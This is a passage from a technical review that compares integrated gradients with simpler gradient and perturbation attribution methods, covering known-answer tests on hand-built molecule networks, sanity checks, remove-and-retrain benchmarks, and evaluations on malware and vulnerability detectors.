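Sanyal and Ren compared their method with others on three movie-review datasets and three language models. For DistilBERT on single sentences, the word-approximation error fell from 0.344 to about 0.23. Removing the top-ranked 20% of words reduced the predicted class's probability by 0.31, compared with 0.25 for ordinary integrated gradients. They report better results in eight of the nine settings. The exception was RoBERTa on long reviews, where the probability fell by 0.20 or less, compared with 0.23 for ordinary integrated gradients, even though the new path stayed closer to real words. Their claim that the improvement in the other eight settings holds for every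 measure is too strong, because with BERT, simpler gradient methods were better on all three datasets at finding words that are sufficient for the prediction on their own.

Their method satisfies completeness only in theory. The proof requires a continuous path, but the calculation jumps from one point to the next and multiplies each jump by the gradient at one end. For the function x², a single jump from 0 to 1 with the gradient taken at 0 gives an attribution of 0 instead of 1. Smaller jumps would reduce the error but put more points between words. This trade-off applies to any method that follows a continuous path between separate symbols. The coordinates of an anchor word also change at different rates, so the method does not preserve symmetry.

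One could build the same kind of path from the 257 vectors in MalConv's lookup table, but staying close to real bytes wouldn't keep the file valid. Changing a single byte can reverse the condition of a jump or, in the header, make a program impossible to load. Similarly, replacing a function name in source code with a similar token may leave a snippet that doesn't compile. The gains on movie reviews are therefore weak evidence of similar gains on malware or vulnerability detectors.

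For yes-or-no features, the Shapley value with a single baseline avoids fractional values because it switches each feature fully on or off. It gives (½, ½) for both x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂, and (0, 0, 1) for the extreme example with three features. But it can still produce combinations of features that no real app has, such as a call to the camera without the permission to use it.

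## Comparison with simpler gradient methods in controlled tests

The plain gradient and gradient times input each take one gradient call, while integrated gradients usually takes between 20 and several hundred. The extra calls don't change the result when the gradient is the same at every point on the path. This happens in linear models, where integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input, and in many networks that are far from linear.

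### When the methods coincide

Suppose the output scales in proportion to the input, so that F(αx) = αF(x) for every positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives

α × ∂F(αx)/∂xᵢ = α × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ,

where the left-hand derivative is the slope at the point αx. Dividing by α shows that the slope at αx equals the slope at x. With a zero baseline, every point on the path has the form αx, so the average slope is simply the slope at the input, and integrated gradients equals gradient times input.

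ReLU networks without bias terms (constants that units add to their weighted sums) have this property. Halving the input halves every weighted sum in the first layer. The ReLU of half a number is half its ReLU, so the first layer's outputs also halve, and the same holds for each later layer up to the logit. For example, F = 2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 4 at the input (3, 1). Its slopes are 2 and −2 along the whole path, so both methods give (6, −2).

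A bias term acts as a threshold, so the output no longer scales in proportion to the input. If F = 2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1), the output at (3, 1) is 2. Gradient times input still gives (6, −2), which adds up to 4. Along the path, the unit outputs zero until α = ½, so integrated gradients gives (3, −1), which adds up to 2. In a network with many units, the thresholds lie at different points on the path, so the two methods can rank features differently.

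*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof by Marco Ancona and colleagues that common versions of LRP and DeepLIFT also equal gradient times input in ReLU networks with a zero baseline and no bias terms. These three methods and integrated gradients can therefore agree perfectly on such a network, and their agreement is not evidence that any of them is right. Most trained classifiers have bias terms, which stop the output from scaling in proportion to the input. A final sigmoid has the same effect, as does the gate in MalConv, which multiplies one response by another that also depends on the file.

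Gradient times input overstates the total attribution for products, the opposite of its error under saturation. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), it gives (1, 1), twice the total that integrated gradients divides into (½, ½). The two methods rank the inputs the same way because this function satisfies F(αx) = αᵏF(x), with k = 2. For any such function, the slope at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the slope at x. The average of αᵏ⁻¹ for α between 0 and 1 is 1/k, so integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by k.

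Gradient times input and integrated gradients can rank features differently when a function mixes terms of different degree. For F = x₁x₂ + 0.8x₃ at (1, 1, 1), gradient times input gives (1, 1, 0.8) and ranks x₃ last, while integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) and ranks it first. Only the integrated gradients values add up to the score of 1.8. Gradient times input totals 2.8 because it counts the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ twice. This makes it unsuitable for dividing up the score, but its values match the drop in score from deleting a single feature, which is 1 for x₁ or x₂ and 0.8 for x₃.

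### Networks with a known rule

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a trained network in advance. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network reads a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and detects one pattern of atoms. When a molecule contains the pattern, the correct explanation is the set of atoms in that pattern.

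The networks work like logic circuits:

1. Each atom starts with a vector that records its element and how many hydrogen atoms are attached to it.
2. Each atom sends a message to its neighbours. The message is a product of three numbers, one each for the sender, the receiver and the bond, so it is zero unless all three are of the right kind.
3. The receiving atom adds up its messages, subtracts a threshold and applies a ReLU. With messages of size 1 and a threshold of 3, for example, it responds only if at least four neighbours fit.
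4. Further layers combine these small findings into larger ones.
5. The last step checks whether any atom meets all the final conditions.

The networks made no mistakes on millions of molecules from the public database PubChem, including more than five million for each network that lacked its pattern. Zeroing an atom's vector has the same effect as removing the atom, because the atom can then neither send nor receive messages. A baseline of zeros therefore literally represents the absence of a molecule, while few baselines for real classifiers represent absence so literally.

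Matuszek and colleagues built two versions of the last step. One outputs the largest value any atom reaches, with no upper limit, and the other caps the score at 1. They then ranked the atoms of up to 10,000 molecules per pattern by the size of their attributions and computed the AUROC, the probability that a random atom from the pattern ranks above a random atom outside it. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. They ran the slower methods, Shapley value sampling and SubgraphX, on at most 100 molecules containing the pattern. SubgraphX searches for an important connected piece of the graph, while GNNExplainer and PGExplainer learn which atoms or bonds to keep. The table gives averages over the 14 patterns.

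| Method | Score without limit | Score capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

Without a limit on the score, integrated gradients has no advantage over a single gradient computation, and all three gradient methods make the same error. Taking the maximum passes the gradient to only one atom, so if a molecule contains the pattern twice, the second copy gets no credit.

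Capping the score saturates these networks completely, so the gradient is exactly zero, in some cases only because software sets the slope of a ReLU at its kink to zero. The simpler methods then give every atom zero, and a ranking in which all atoms tie scores 0.5. This overstates the gap between integrated gradients and the simpler methods that is likely in practice, because a confident sigmoid classifier has a small but nonzero gradient, which can still rank the features.

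### How an atom outside the pattern gets credit

With the capped score, integrated gradients ranked the atoms of every tested molecule perfectly for 11 of the 14 patterns. It failed on 39 of 7,660 molecules for Pattern 1, on 173 of 1,137 for Pattern 4 and on 2 of 31 for Pattern 5. Matuszek and colleagues traced the failures on Patterns 4 and 5 to individual weights, which is hardly possible in a trained network.

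Pattern 4 contains a nitrogen atom that has two ethyl groups (short carbon chains) and is joined to an ester by another chain. The nitrogen may have three or four carbon neighbours, and the network has a separate circuit for each case. In the example Matuszek and colleagues analyse, the nitrogen has four, and the fourth is a methyl group, a single carbon that isn't part of the pattern.

At fraction α of the path, the sender, the receiver and the bond all have strength α, so each message has size α³. The unit that checks for four carbon neighbours computes

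ReLU(4α³ − 3).

The unit's response stays at zero until α³ exceeds ¾, at about α = 0.91, and then rises to 1. During this rise, all four neighbours affect the response. Raising the methyl carbon's strength by a small amount ε increases its message by εα² and the unit's response by the same amount. The increase passes through three more layers, each with its own thresholds, and reaches the output from about α = 0.96, with a peak near 0.98. Integrated gradients adds up these slopes, so the methyl carbon ranks above two atoms that do belong to the pattern.

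The network detects the pattern with or without the methyl group. When the group is absent, the circuit for three neighbours detects the pattern instead. The score falls only when the methyl group is partly present and the rest of the molecule is complete, because half a methyl group switches off the circuit for three neighbours but does not fully activate the circuit for four.

In Pattern 5, a ring carbon outside the pattern received more credit than some atoms in the pattern. When the rest of the molecule is at full strength, raising this carbon from zero to full strength leaves the score at 1. But when the whole molecule is at 98% strength, the network is close to its threshold, and the carbon has a small effect on a neighbouring atom that carries through six layers to the output.

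Whether these are errors depends on what an attribution should describe. The functions do have those slopes along the path, completeness holds, and the attributions correctly describe how the network's output rises from an empty input to the molecule. But they misdescribe the rule the network uses to classify real molecules, which is what most users want to know.

Matuszek and colleagues then deliberately made the fault worse. They rebuilt the network for Pattern 12, which looks for a carbon atom with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, and added four layers that only pass results on. The layers pass on an atom's result if the atom has a neighbour that itself has a neighbour, which is true of every atom in a molecule of two or more atoms. The new network gave the same answers in their checks on a million molecules. But the share of molecules with a perfect ranking fell from 100% to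 7.6%, because every neighbour now has a nonzero gradient along the path. The average AUROC was still 0.97, so the average can be high even when nearly every explanation contains a mistake. The drop in perfect rankings does not violate implementation invariance, because the two networks give different outputs on fractional inputs.

Matuszek and colleagues also built a network of a more common type, which detects whether a molecule contains both fluorine and a carbon–oxygen double bond. Here the plain gradient did best, with an average AUROC of 0.79 against 0.71 for both integrated gradients and gradient times input. This network represents oxygen by a vector of zeros, which is also the baseline, so integrated gradients can't attribute any of the output to oxygen. The plain gradient can, because it includes the slopes of vector entries that the atom doesn't use, but they call this an accident.

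### Planted features in trained networks

A second kind of known-answer test trains the network as usual but plants a shortcut in the data. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) did this for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. The study added one artificial yes-or-no feature, present in 95% of the nodes of a chosen class and 5% of the others, and trained a new network. It then computed integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 50 steps for ten varied nodes of that class and ranked the features by average absolute attribution.

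The planted feature ranked first in 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, second in one and third in one. This is good evidence that the method can expose a strong shortcut in a network that was trained rather than wired by hand. It does little to show an advantage over simpler gradients, because Sahoo and Mishra compared their rankings with random features and with the most frequent features of each class. The plain gradient might also rank such a strong shortcut first.

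Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared the methods directly and got a less encouraging result. They trained small classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, building on the language model GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal activity into thousands of features. For a linear classifier, integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP were algebraically identical. For a classifier with one hidden layer, the rank correlations between them ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

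The rankings matched the measured effects much less closely. Xie and Al-Moubayed changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how far its preference shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful". The correlation with the size of these shifts was about 0.28 for integrated gradients and SHAP and 0.20 for gradient times input. None of the three predicted the direction of the shifts significantly better than chance. Part of the gap may arise because the attribution methods explained the small classifier, while the interventions measured effects in GPT-2. The classifier may use features that GPT-2 hardly relies on when it picks its next word.

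They also edited sentences so that the cause of the change was known. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, the attributions identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing. This is probably because a feature that is no longer active is near its baseline value and so gets almost no attribution, like the missing signature in the earlier example.

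### Why a map can resemble its input

Before these tests, researchers mostly judged attribution methods on photographs, by drawing the attributions as a map and looking at it. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can be badly misleading. Their weight-randomization test replaces a trained network's learned weights with random ones and compares the maps from before and after. If the maps explain what the network has learned, they should change. The team replaced the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, in 17 stages for Inception v3, a large image classifier.

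When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's layers in stages, starting from the top, the plain gradient's maps changed. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages. The rank correlation between the old and new maps also stayed high if the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions, but with the signs included, it dropped to about zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers.

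A second test kept the network's design but shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on their training data, but did no better than chance on new images. The plain gradient's maps again changed greatly. The maps of integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and handwritten digits remained recognisable in them. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

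Multiplying by the input explains most of this. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution from every network, trained or not, and bright pixels tend to get large values. To isolate the effect, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random vectors instead of gradients. The image's structure dominated the products, especially when most of its pixels were zero.

Security data often have even more zeros. Suppose an Android detector has 10,000 yes-or-no features and an app has 50 of them. With a baseline of zeros, only those 50 can get a nonzero attribution. Two unrelated networks will then have the same top 50 features by absolute value, as long as each gives all 50 a nonzero attribution. Two random lists of 50 would share only 0.25 features on average. A high overlap between explanations is therefore weak evidence unless one also compares the order and signs of the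 features the app has. Padding has the same effect in byte-level detectors that use an empty file as the baseline.

This resemblance follows from comparing the input with a baseline, so it isn't a defect in itself. However, a sensible-looking map doesn't show that the network has learned something sensible.

The test also has weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its results depend on the data. On specially built tasks, where each image held several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. Guided backpropagation may therefore have failed earlier partly because the photographs had one central object, which almost any network will pick out. Adebayo and colleagues also rescaled all maps to the same range before comparing them, which removes the information in the sum of the attributions. Passing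 the test proves little, because a method that returned random numbers would pass easily.

### Removing pixels and retraining

The other well-known test from 2018 measures whether the top-ranked features carry information. Simply deleting them and rerunning the network doesn't settle this, because the damaged images are off-distribution inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore retrained the network on damaged images:

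1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the changed training images, five times for each setting.
4. Measure its accuracy on the changed test images. The better the ranking, the further accuracy should fall.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the first drop occurred because the altered photographs were unlike those the original network was trained on.

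Hooker and colleagues confirmed this on a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features carried information. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, as it would have with a good ranking, but when they retrained the model, accuracy held until they started removing the informative features.

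The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than a random ranking on all three collections of photographs, at every fraction of pixels removed. The three methods differed little from one another, with 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points between the best and worst when 90% of the pixels were removed. Integrating the gradients along a path from a black baseline, in 25 steps, gave no clear benefit.

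Squaring the attributions before ranking them raised all three methods slightly above random. Squaring moves strongly negative attributions towards the top of the ranking, so the bad result came partly from treating evidence against a class as unimportant. Squaring the attributions and then averaging them over 15 noisy copies of the image did far better than random.

Others found the same weakness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that integrated gradients did badly at finding important pixels despite its axioms. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest were removed.

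But a faithful explanation can fail this test. Suppose two features are exact copies and a network uses only the first. A correct method ranks the first at the top and the copy at zero. If the first is removed, a retrained network will switch to the copy without losing accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one being explained and that redundant features can hide the effect of removing one. They argue that removing different fractions of the features would reveal the redundancy, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is removed. This helps when the copies rank close together, but not when a correct method puts them at opposite ends of the ranking.

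Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so when a method scatters its top pixels over an object, removing them leaves enough neighbours for a new network to fill the gaps. Removing the top pixels of a blurry map takes out the whole object. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry maps in this test and in ROAD, a later variant. The CIFAR-10 experiment from 2021 supports this finding, because smoothing one method's maps was enough to raise its score to the level of the best. Integrated gradients tends to produce scattered maps, so its poor scores are partly due to their texture. The scores are still evidence against using its top pixels to decide which information in a dataset is indispensable.

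### From planted rules to malware detectors

The rebuilt network for Pattern 12 is enough to show that integrated gradients doesn't always rank the parts of a decision rule first, even when the network makes no errors. Matuszek and colleagues make no claim about how often this happens in trained networks. They also warn against using their scores to rank the methods. They picked the patterns by hand for variety in size, and none of the patterns contains a ring.

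A method's success in these tests is weaker evidence of how it will perform on a real malware detector than its failure would be. The rules in the tests are short and complete, so the correct answer is a known set of atoms or a single feature. A malware detector probably adds up many weak signs, some of them duplicates, so no list of bytes is the correct answer. The hand-built networks also have a baseline that represents absence, whereas no working program is empty. Finally, a few known weights determine how these networks behave at fractional inputs, while a trained detector's behaviour there is a by-product of training and as prone to spurious gradients as the network with the extra layers.

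Planting a known signal in a detector's training data would make a more informative test. One could add a fixed string to some of the malicious training files, retrain the detector, and insert the same string into benign files to confirm that it raises their scores. If it does, the string's bytes should receive some of the highest attributions in malicious files that contain it. Running the plain gradient and gradient times input on the same files would show whether integrating along a path improves the attributions enough to justify the extra computation. Repeating the experiment with the string in fewer malicious files would show how weak its association with malware can be before each method fails to detect it.

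## Removing the highlighted features from security classifiers

Researchers can test an explanation on any trained detector by deleting the top-ranked features and measuring how far the score falls, because this requires no planted string or known answer. Warnecke and colleagues centred their comparison of explanation methods for security on this test. They recommend integrated gradients and LRP as general-purpose methods. Their results give good support for preferring these two to methods that use only a detector's outputs, but weaker support for preferring them to simpler gradient methods.

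### Four detectors and six methods

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published detectors and checked them on the original data:

- *Drebin+*, a network with two hidden layers, on 129,013 Android apps (98.0% accuracy)
- *Mimicus+*, with the same layout, on 10,000 PDF documents, half of them malicious (99.4%)
- *DAMD*, a convolutional network that reads opcodes, on 2,123 Android apps (94.9%)
- *VulDeePecker*, a recurrent network that reads code token by token, on 39,757 snippets, of which 10,444 are vulnerable (90.8%)

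Of the six explanation methods, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and LRP use the network's weights, while LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need only its outputs. LIME sets random features of the input to 0, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model whose coefficients become the attributions. SHAP works similarly but weights the altered inputs so that the result approximates Shapley values. LEMNA, designed for security data, fits a mixture of several linear models.

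The methods often disagreed about the ten most important features. In one snippet with a buffer overflow, integrated gradients highlighted a call to the function wmemset. LIME highlighted a later call to memmove and counted wmemset as evidence against a vulnerability. Reading the code doesn't settle which explanation matches the network, so the study measured it:

1. Rank the features by attribution.
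2. Remove the top k. For Drebin+ and Mimicus+, this means setting them to 0. For DAMD, it means replacing each opcode with a no-op, an instruction that does nothing, and for VulDeePecker, replacing each token's embedding with a vector of zeros.
3. Record the new score of the class that the detector originally predicted.
4. Repeat for larger k, average over the samples, and compute the area under the resulting curve.

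A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a smaller area is better.

| Detector | Integrated gradients | LRP | Plain gradient | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

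Integrated gradients has the best average area, 0.431, ahead of LRP (0.454), LIME (0.582) and the plain gradient (0.600). But about 95% of its average lead over the plain gradient comes from DAMD and VulDeePecker. On the two detectors that use feature vectors, it leads by only 0.026 and 0.007. On VulDeePecker, LIME is slightly ahead of integrated gradients. The study doesn't report margins of error for these areas, so differences as small as 0.003 or 0.007 aren't good grounds for preferring one method over another.

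Integrated gradients' lead over LIME grew with the number of features. LIME used 500 altered copies per input for every detector, however many features the input had. It matched integrated gradients on VulDeePecker, which has 50 tokens, but fell behind by 0.051 on Mimicus+, which has 135 features, by 0.134 on Drebin+, which has thousands, and by 0.420 on DAMD, whose largest apps have about half a million opcodes. LIME can't determine half a million weights from 500 samples. The detectors differ in other ways too, but LIME may have lost mainly because it had too few samples, and using more might narrow the gap but would take more computation.

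### Multiplying by the input

The LRP results suggest that integrated gradients improves so much on the plain gradient on DAMD and VulDeePecker because it uses the feature's value as well as the slope, rather than because it averages along a path. LRP also uses both, whereas the plain gradient uses only the slope. As noted earlier, common versions of LRP equal gradient times input in some ReLU networks. LRP makes a single backward pass and follows no path, yet it closes 99% of the gap between the plain gradient and integrated gradients on DAMD, and 82% on VulDeePecker.

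Multiplying by the feature's value makes little difference for yes-or-no features, because a feature that is present has the value 1. LRP and the plain gradient therefore got almost the same areas on Drebin+ and identical ones on Mimicus+.

For embeddings, adding up a token's slopes without multiplying them by its embedding values can reverse the ranking. Suppose a score is linear in the embeddings of two tokens, each with two coordinates. Token A has the embedding (0.1, 0.1) and the slopes (3, 3), while token B has the embedding (2, −2) and the slopes (1, −1). Adding up the slopes gives 6 for A and 0 for B, but replacing A with zeros lowers the score by 0.6, while replacing B with zeros lowers it by 4. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give 0.6 for A and 4 for B.

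Warnecke and colleagues did not test gradient times input, so their study can't show how much averaging gradients along the path contributes. This step is why integrated gradients needs more computation.

### When the replacement value is also the baseline

Removing features by setting them to 0 can favour integrated gradients for a reason unrelated to the quality of its explanations. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions explain how the classifier's output changes as the features go from 0 to their actual values, and the test reverses that change. When all the features have been removed, the total drop in output equals the sum of the attributions. An explanation that uses another baseline can be just as correct and still score worse on this test.

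Suppose an intrusion detector has the logit 3a + 2b, where a measures failed logins and b measures session length. The flow being explained has a = 1 and b = 2, and normal traffic has a = 0 and b = 2. A baseline of zeros gives attributions of 3 for failed logins and 4 for session length, so it ranks session length first. A baseline of normal traffic gives 3 and 0, so it ranks failed logins first. If the test removes each feature by setting it to 0, the logit drops by 3 and 4, which matches the zero baseline. If the test inserts normal values instead, the drops are 3 and 0, which matches the normal baseline. The test on photographs described earlier had the same problem, because blurred baselines did well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring.

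Warnecke and colleagues mention a vector of zeros as an example of a baseline but do not state which baseline they used. Their results on PDF documents suggest that it was 0 for at least one feature, pos_page_avg. Integrated gradients ranked this feature among the highest for malware, although it occurs in 100% of both benign and malicious documents. Because Mimicus+ uses binary values, the feature was probably 1 in every document, and it could then get a nonzero attribution only if its baseline value was not 1. If the baseline was zero for all features, it was the same as the replacement value for Drebin+, Mimicus+ and VulDeePecker.

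DAMD is less exposed to this problem because a no-op has its own learned embedding, which generally isn't a vector of zeros. Integrated gradients still beat the plain gradient by 0.359 on DAMD. The confound also can't explain the lead of integrated gradients over LIME and SHAP, because both of those methods learn from copies of the input in which some features are 0.

A related bias could hurt the plain gradient on Drebin+. The gradient can rank a permission highly even though the app doesn't request it, and removing a feature that is already 0 has no effect. LRP avoids this by giving absent features zero relevance, but it scored no better than the plain gradient, so the bias probably made little difference.

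### Other reasons for a falling score

Removing features also produces inputs unlike the training data, such as an Android app that wouldn't run because its most important instructions have become no-ops. Part of the drop in score may come from this damage. Hooker and colleagues retrained their models on the altered images for this reason, but Warnecke and colleagues kept the original detectors.

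The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) makes the same objection to tests without retraining. It compares studies that use satellite images and climate data. In these studies, integrated gradients and gradient times input often score low, while occlusion, which covers parts of the input one at a time, generally scores high. The good results on security data may therefore be partly due to the type of data or the choice of test.

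A random ranking would show how much of the drop occurs no matter which features one removes. Warnecke and colleagues don't report one, although their findings suggest that this comparison matters. They observe that setting random features of a malicious sample to 0 tends to make the verdict benign, whereas a benign sample usually stays benign. So even a poor ranking can produce a falling curve for malware, and even a good one may leave the curve almost flat for benign files.

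Measuring the probability instead of the logit adds another distortion. Suppose two features each add 4 to a detector's logit and everything else subtracts 1. The logit is 7 and the probability is 0.999. Removing one feature lowers the probability only to 0.953, but removing the second as well lowers it to 0.27. The second removal causes nearly all of the drop, even though the two features are equally important. When a detector is very confident, removing the top-ranked features can therefore have little effect at first, even if the ranking is correct.

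Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, found an extreme case outside security when they tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. For one tree-based model, the removal score was about 0.62 whether they replaced 3 or 82 of the 83 features. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence, but the score would also stay flat if the prediction depended only on the first three features. In either case, the test could not distinguish SHAP from LIME.

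### Sparsity, repeatability and speed

Warnecke and colleagues also compared how many features an analyst would have to inspect. They rescaled each explanation to the range from −1 to 1 and measured how strongly the values cluster around zero, with 1 as the best possible score. Integrated gradients and the plain gradient scored 0.847 and 0.846 on Drebin+, 0.858 and 0.856 on Mimicus+, 0.999 and 0.949 on DAMD, and 0.839 and 0.816 on VulDeePecker. The difference is again negligible on Drebin+ and Mimicus+, which use feature vectors.

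Sparse explanations help most on DAMD, where nobody could read half a million attributions. For one malicious app, LRP left 14 opcodes above a threshold of 0.2 and LEMNA left 2,048. However, the sparsity measure depends heavily on the largest value, so a single huge but spurious attribution pushes all the others towards zero and improves the score. The study rightly treats sparsity as useful only alongside a good removal result.

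The repeatability test ran each method three times on the same inputs and compared the top features. Integrated gradients, LRP and the plain gradient scored 1.0 because their calculations involve no random numbers, while LIME scored between 0.04 and 0.48. A method that ranked bytes by their position in the file would also score 1.0. The test doesn't measure whether an explanation survives a small change to the file or a retraining of the network.

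Another criterion was whether a method can produce a usable explanation for every input. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA explain a prediction using altered copies of the input, and they have no change to explain unless some copies fall into the opposite class. Warnecke and colleagues set the minimum at 5% of the copies. On Drebin+, 66% of samples fell short, compared with 45% on DAMD, 14% on Mimicus+ and 7% on VulDeePecker. Most of those on Drebin+ and DAMD were benign. Integrated gradients always returns numbers, but they may not help much with a benign app either. If the baseline is an empty app that also scores as benign, the attributions only divide up the difference between the two scores, which is close to zero.

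On an ordinary processor, integrated gradients took 0.11 seconds per sample on Drebin+, 0.69 on DAMD and 0.40 on VulDeePecker, compared with 0.008, 0.011 and 0.0008 seconds for the plain gradient. The study's summary lists both integrated gradients and LRP as needing less than 50 milliseconds, but the study's averages are 300 milliseconds for integrated gradients and 50 for LRP. The difference is too small for an analyst to notice on a single alert, but it adds up for a developer who wants to explain every file in a large collection.

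The sixth criterion was resistance to manipulation. They rated all six methods as weak on it, based on attacks in the literature rather than their own tests.

The results justify the recommendation for detectors that read opcodes or code tokens. LRP is the faster choice for these, and LIME is competitive on short snippets. For detectors like Drebin+ and Mimicus+, the plain gradient finds features that are nearly as effective, and it runs about 14 times faster on Drebin+ and about 7 times faster on Mimicus+. Integrated gradients is still preferable there if the analyst needs the attributions to add up to the change in score, which the removal test doesn't measure.

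All three gradient-based methods need the network's weights, which vendors of commercial detectors rarely share. To work around this, Warnecke and colleagues trained substitute networks on the predictions of Drebin+ and Mimicus+ and explained the substitutes with LRP. The substitutes' top ten features overlapped with the originals' by about 70% on Drebin+ and 55% on Mimicus+, so an analyst using a substitute would miss three to five of the original's top ten.

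### Accidental patterns in the training data

Warnecke and colleagues got the study's most practical results by reading the explanations and looking for features that influence the verdict but have little to do with security.

For Mimicus+, the strongest signs of malware were two counts of JavaScript elements. JavaScript appears in 88% of the malicious documents and 6% of the benign ones. It is a sensible warning sign, but attackers can easily evade a detector that relies on it so heavily by hiding the script or doing without it. The explanations also highlighted the number of trailer sections and of boxes in US letter format, which hardly indicate an attack. The strongest sign of a benign document was the presence of fonts, which 98.4% of the benign documents and 20.8% of the malicious ones contain. With a baseline of zeros, a malicious document's lack of fonts would get no attribution,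 although it is probably part of why the network flags the document.

Drebin+ treated a touchscreen, an entry in the app launcher and the permission to use the internet as signs of a benign app, although malicious apps often have them too. Its signs of malware made more sense. For example, they included the permission to send text messages, which the FakeInstaller malware family uses to secretly text premium numbers.

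Many of the highlighted tokens in VulDeePecker's snippets were semicolons, brackets and equals signs. The 50-token limit can also remove the code needed to recognise a vulnerability. Warnecke and colleagues suspect that the network overfits its training data.

The explanations for DAMD were the most convincing. In every sample of the GoldDream malware family, integrated gradients and LRP highlighted the same opcode sequence. It belongs to a function that intercepts text messages and phone calls and stores the information before the malware sends it to a server. The study claims to have found accidental patterns in all four systems, but its examples cover only the three other than DAMD.

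The frequencies of JavaScript and fonts come from the documents themselves, so they independently confirm that these features separate the two classes. The finding about semicolons has no such support. The network may wrongly rely on them, or integrated gradients may have given them some of the credit for a nearby function call. Retraining VulDeePecker without punctuation and measuring its accuracy would help to decide between these explanations.

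### Later comparisons on security data

Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, included gradient times input, which was missing from the earlier study. They worked with a detector of unusual events in system logs, a PDF malware detector similar to Mimicus+, and image classifiers under attack. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the attributions and the drops in probability when features were changed. This is stricter than the removal area because the attributions have to match the drops in size as well as order. The table gives their averages for seven of the methods.

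| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Relative output stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.777 | 0.875 | 16.4 |
| Occlusion | 0.676 | 0.743 | 10.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.668 | 0.874 | 12.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.667 | 0.873 | 16.4 |
| LIME | 0.217 | 0.562 | 12.1 |
| SHAP | 0.171 | 0.426 | 12.3 |
| Plain gradient | 0.105 | 0.443 | 6.8 |

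Gradient times input closes 84% of the gap in faithfulness between the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and nearly all of the gap in sparsity. This fits the earlier interpretation of the LRP results, that most of the gain comes from multiplying by the input and integrating along the path adds a smaller improvement. The plain gradient also does poorly partly because of how faithfulness is defined. In a linear model, setting a feature to 0 changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so the weight alone correlates badly with the drop in output when features have very different scales.

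The last column compares changes in the explanation with changes in the network's output. Integrated gradients did worse there than the plain gradient.

One of the successes that Bhusal and colleagues report for integrated gradients may be a failure. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, as Adebayo and colleagues had done, and computed the correlation between the old and new attributions. They treat a high value as good and give integrated gradients the best score, 0.994. But if this score is the correlation itself, the attributions hardly changed even though randomizing the weights erased everything the network had learned.

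Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, compared integrated gradients with a rival of their own. XSEC is a network that classifies an input by comparing selected features with learned examples of each class, and it uses the same comparison as its explanation. They ran it on five datasets: PDF malware, phishing websites, network intrusions, families of Windows malware and types of network attack. Instead of setting features to 0, they gave them random values in three tests:

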